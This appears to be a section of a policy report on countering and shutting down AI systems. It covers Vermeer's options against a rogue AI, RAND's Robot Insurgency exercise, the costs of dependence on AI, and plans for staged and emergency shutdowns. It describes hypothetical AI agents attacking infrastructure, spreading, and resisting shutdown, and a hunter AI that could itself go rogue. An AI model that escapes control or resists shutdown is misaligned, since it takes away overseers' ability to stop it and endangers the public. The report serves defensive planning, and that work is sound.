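A nuclear weapon that explodes in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines on the ground. Vermeer finds that using such pulses against an AI system would make sense only if four things were true:

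- The pulse would damage enough of the equipment that the AI needs.
- The attacker would have enough weapons and the means to deliver them.
- The damage would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers wouldn't mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

The first is very uncertain because buildings weaken the pulse, large computing facilities may weaken it more than most, and nobody can measure the full effect without setting off a weapon. The second depends on the area to be covered. One explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

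The third condition could fail even if the weapons worked, because an AI with protected machines or stored backups might recover sooner than a society without electricity. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially in a worldwide attack.

### Sending AI tools against a rogue system

Vermeer's third option would do less damage to infrastructure. One kind of tool, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another kind, hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue system and delete it.

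A hunter could have an important advantage in computing power, because governments and companies could give it whole data centres while a rogue system might have to steal from scattered devices. But the restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might make it too slow or predictable to win, and loosening them could let it become a second rogue system. Digital vermin might be hard to remove afterwards, and building an off-switch into them would give the rogue system something to attack.

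Vermeer judges these AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still speculative. He suggests combining the three, with AI tools first, an internet shutdown next and a nuclear pulse only as a last resort. However, disconnecting the internet would also cut the AI tools off from many of their targets. He concludes that existing methods may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and planning with other countries more important.

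### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Deciding whom to act against may be as hard as finding a method that works. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each run, 11 to 14 current or former officials and policy analysts played senior advisers to the US president.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and their goals were unknown.

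The players' choices in the first half depended on who or what they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly ask China for help while preparing to fight it, so acting on a wrong guess could have ruined the best response.

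The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They found that the government was poorly prepared to shut down only the dangerous systems. It would need to know which machines were in use, which were most vulnerable and which companies could switch them off, some of them abroad. The players didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first and fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted better estimates of the harm their own emergency measures would do.

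Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to reveal what decision-makers would want in a crisis. It doesn't show how likely such an attack is, and because the players only discussed the measures, it doesn't show whether they would work. Still, the lack of a plan for a targeted shutdown matters even in much milder cases, since a government without one may have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down more than it needs to.

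### Why dependence makes a shutdown more harmful

A series of outages in November 2026 shows how many people can depend on a few systems. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026) reports that more than 450 million Microsoft 365 users couldn't send or receive email. Within days, other failures halted US air travel, disrupted banking at JPMorgan Chase and brought down the National Security Agency's internal network. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US government said it had no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. There was also no evidence that AI had caused them, but deliberately shutting down a widely used AI system could affect as many people.

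The harm from a shutdown can grow faster than AI's share of the work. Suppose AI does 20% of a country's work and people could take over three-quarters of that in an emergency. A shutdown would stop 5% of the country's work. Now suppose AI does 80%, and people could take over only an eighth of that because few of them still know how to do it. A shutdown would then stop 70% of the country's work, fourteen times as much as before, although AI's share is only four times as large.

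A higher cost also means that authorities need stronger evidence before they act. If they care only about the average outcome, a shutdown is worthwhile when

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the AI systems will otherwise cause a disaster, *s* is the chance that a shutdown would prevent it, *H* is the harm from the disaster and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose *H* is 100 and a shutdown is certain to work. If it costs 5, it is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 5%. If it costs 70, the chance must exceed 70%. And if the costly shutdown has only an even chance of working, it isn't worthwhile even when disaster is certain.

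Dependence on AI systems weakens people's leverage over them. A threat to switch them off is hard to believe if carrying it out would do people almost as much harm as the disaster it was meant to prevent. The same is true of a government's threats against an AI company whose models run the country's hospitals and payment systems.

### Why several suppliers help, and what they make harder

Customers lose less in a withdrawal if they can switch to another model, as the programmers did in June. But the programmers switched to another Anthropic model, which wouldn't have helped if the whole company had had to stop. Having several suppliers protects against that. Suppose five suppliers each do a fifth of a country's AI work, and each could take on 15% more. If one stops, the other four can absorb 12 of the lost 20 percentage points, so 8% of the work stops, whereas all of it would stop with a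 single supplier. Spare capacity matters as much as the number of suppliers, because five suppliers already at full capacity couldn't absorb any of the lost work.

Variety also makes it easier to withdraw one faulty model, because doing so causes less disruption. But it makes a complete shutdown harder, since the authorities must reach every supplier. If each supplier independently has a 90% chance of stopping in time, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five suppliers and 12% with 20. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from the people who have already downloaded it.

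The June withdrawal gave firms and governments reasons to make their AI harder for others to withdraw. *Total Recall*, by the consultancy Forrester, advised companies to look for suppliers in other regions and to keep exploring the option of running models on their own computers "to avoid external control". *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries now have a strong incentive to build their own leading models or buy from less restrictive partners. These measures are sensible protection against arbitrary withdrawal orders, but they would be equally effective against justified ones.

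Withdrawing a model also achieves less when substitutes are available, because a criminal may be able to switch to another model just as an honest programmer can. Withdrawal prevents the most misuse when the model can do something dangerous that no other available model can, but honest users may also lose the most in those cases.

Fallbacks that don't use AI avoid much of this conflict. A hospital that could schedule appointments on paper or with simple software would keep working after a complete AI shutdown, and the authorities wouldn't have another AI system to find. The hospital would work more slowly and would have to keep paying to train its staff in the fallback.

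### Preparing for a shutdown

Forrester recommends that firms list every process that depends on one particular model and test the replacement before they need it. The replacement shouldn't share the original's faults, because switching models doesn't help if the same newly discovered trick can hijack both.

A staged shutdown could leave fewer jobs half-finished. An operator would first stop agents from accepting new work, then let them finish or hand over what they had started, and then switch them off. Gartner suggested ranking processes by how important they are to the business, how independently the AI acts, how easily people can reverse its actions and how much the process depends on the model. Operators could also use this ranking to decide which services to restore first.

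A staged shutdown suits a faulty system that isn't resisting, but it could be disastrous against one that is spreading. If rogue agents doubled the number of machines they controlled every hour, they would control 64 times as many by the end of a six-hour shutdown. Operators would therefore also need a way to shut systems down immediately, and a rule for when to use it.

Rehearsing a shutdown would reveal dependencies that a written list had missed. For example, a bank could switch off its main model for an hour at a quiet time and see which services failed. It might find that staff could still approve payments, but that fraud checks on those payments had stopped because they used the same model. Regular rehearsals would also help employees keep the skills they would need in a real shutdown. Each rehearsal would cause some disruption, but the bank could choose the hour and switch the model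 back on if something went wrong.

Governments would need to rehearse shutdowns with the companies that run the systems. Some players in the RAND exercise wanted physical off-switches in robots and other machines, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over a network. Two groups discussed the risks of these switches to security and civil rights, since anyone who gained control of them could disable equipment that people relied on.

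The players in one run pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised the phone and computer networks they would use to respond, so they wanted a separate, secure way to communicate. All four groups wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. A government would have to set up both before a crisis, because it would struggle to do so just after disconnecting its networks.
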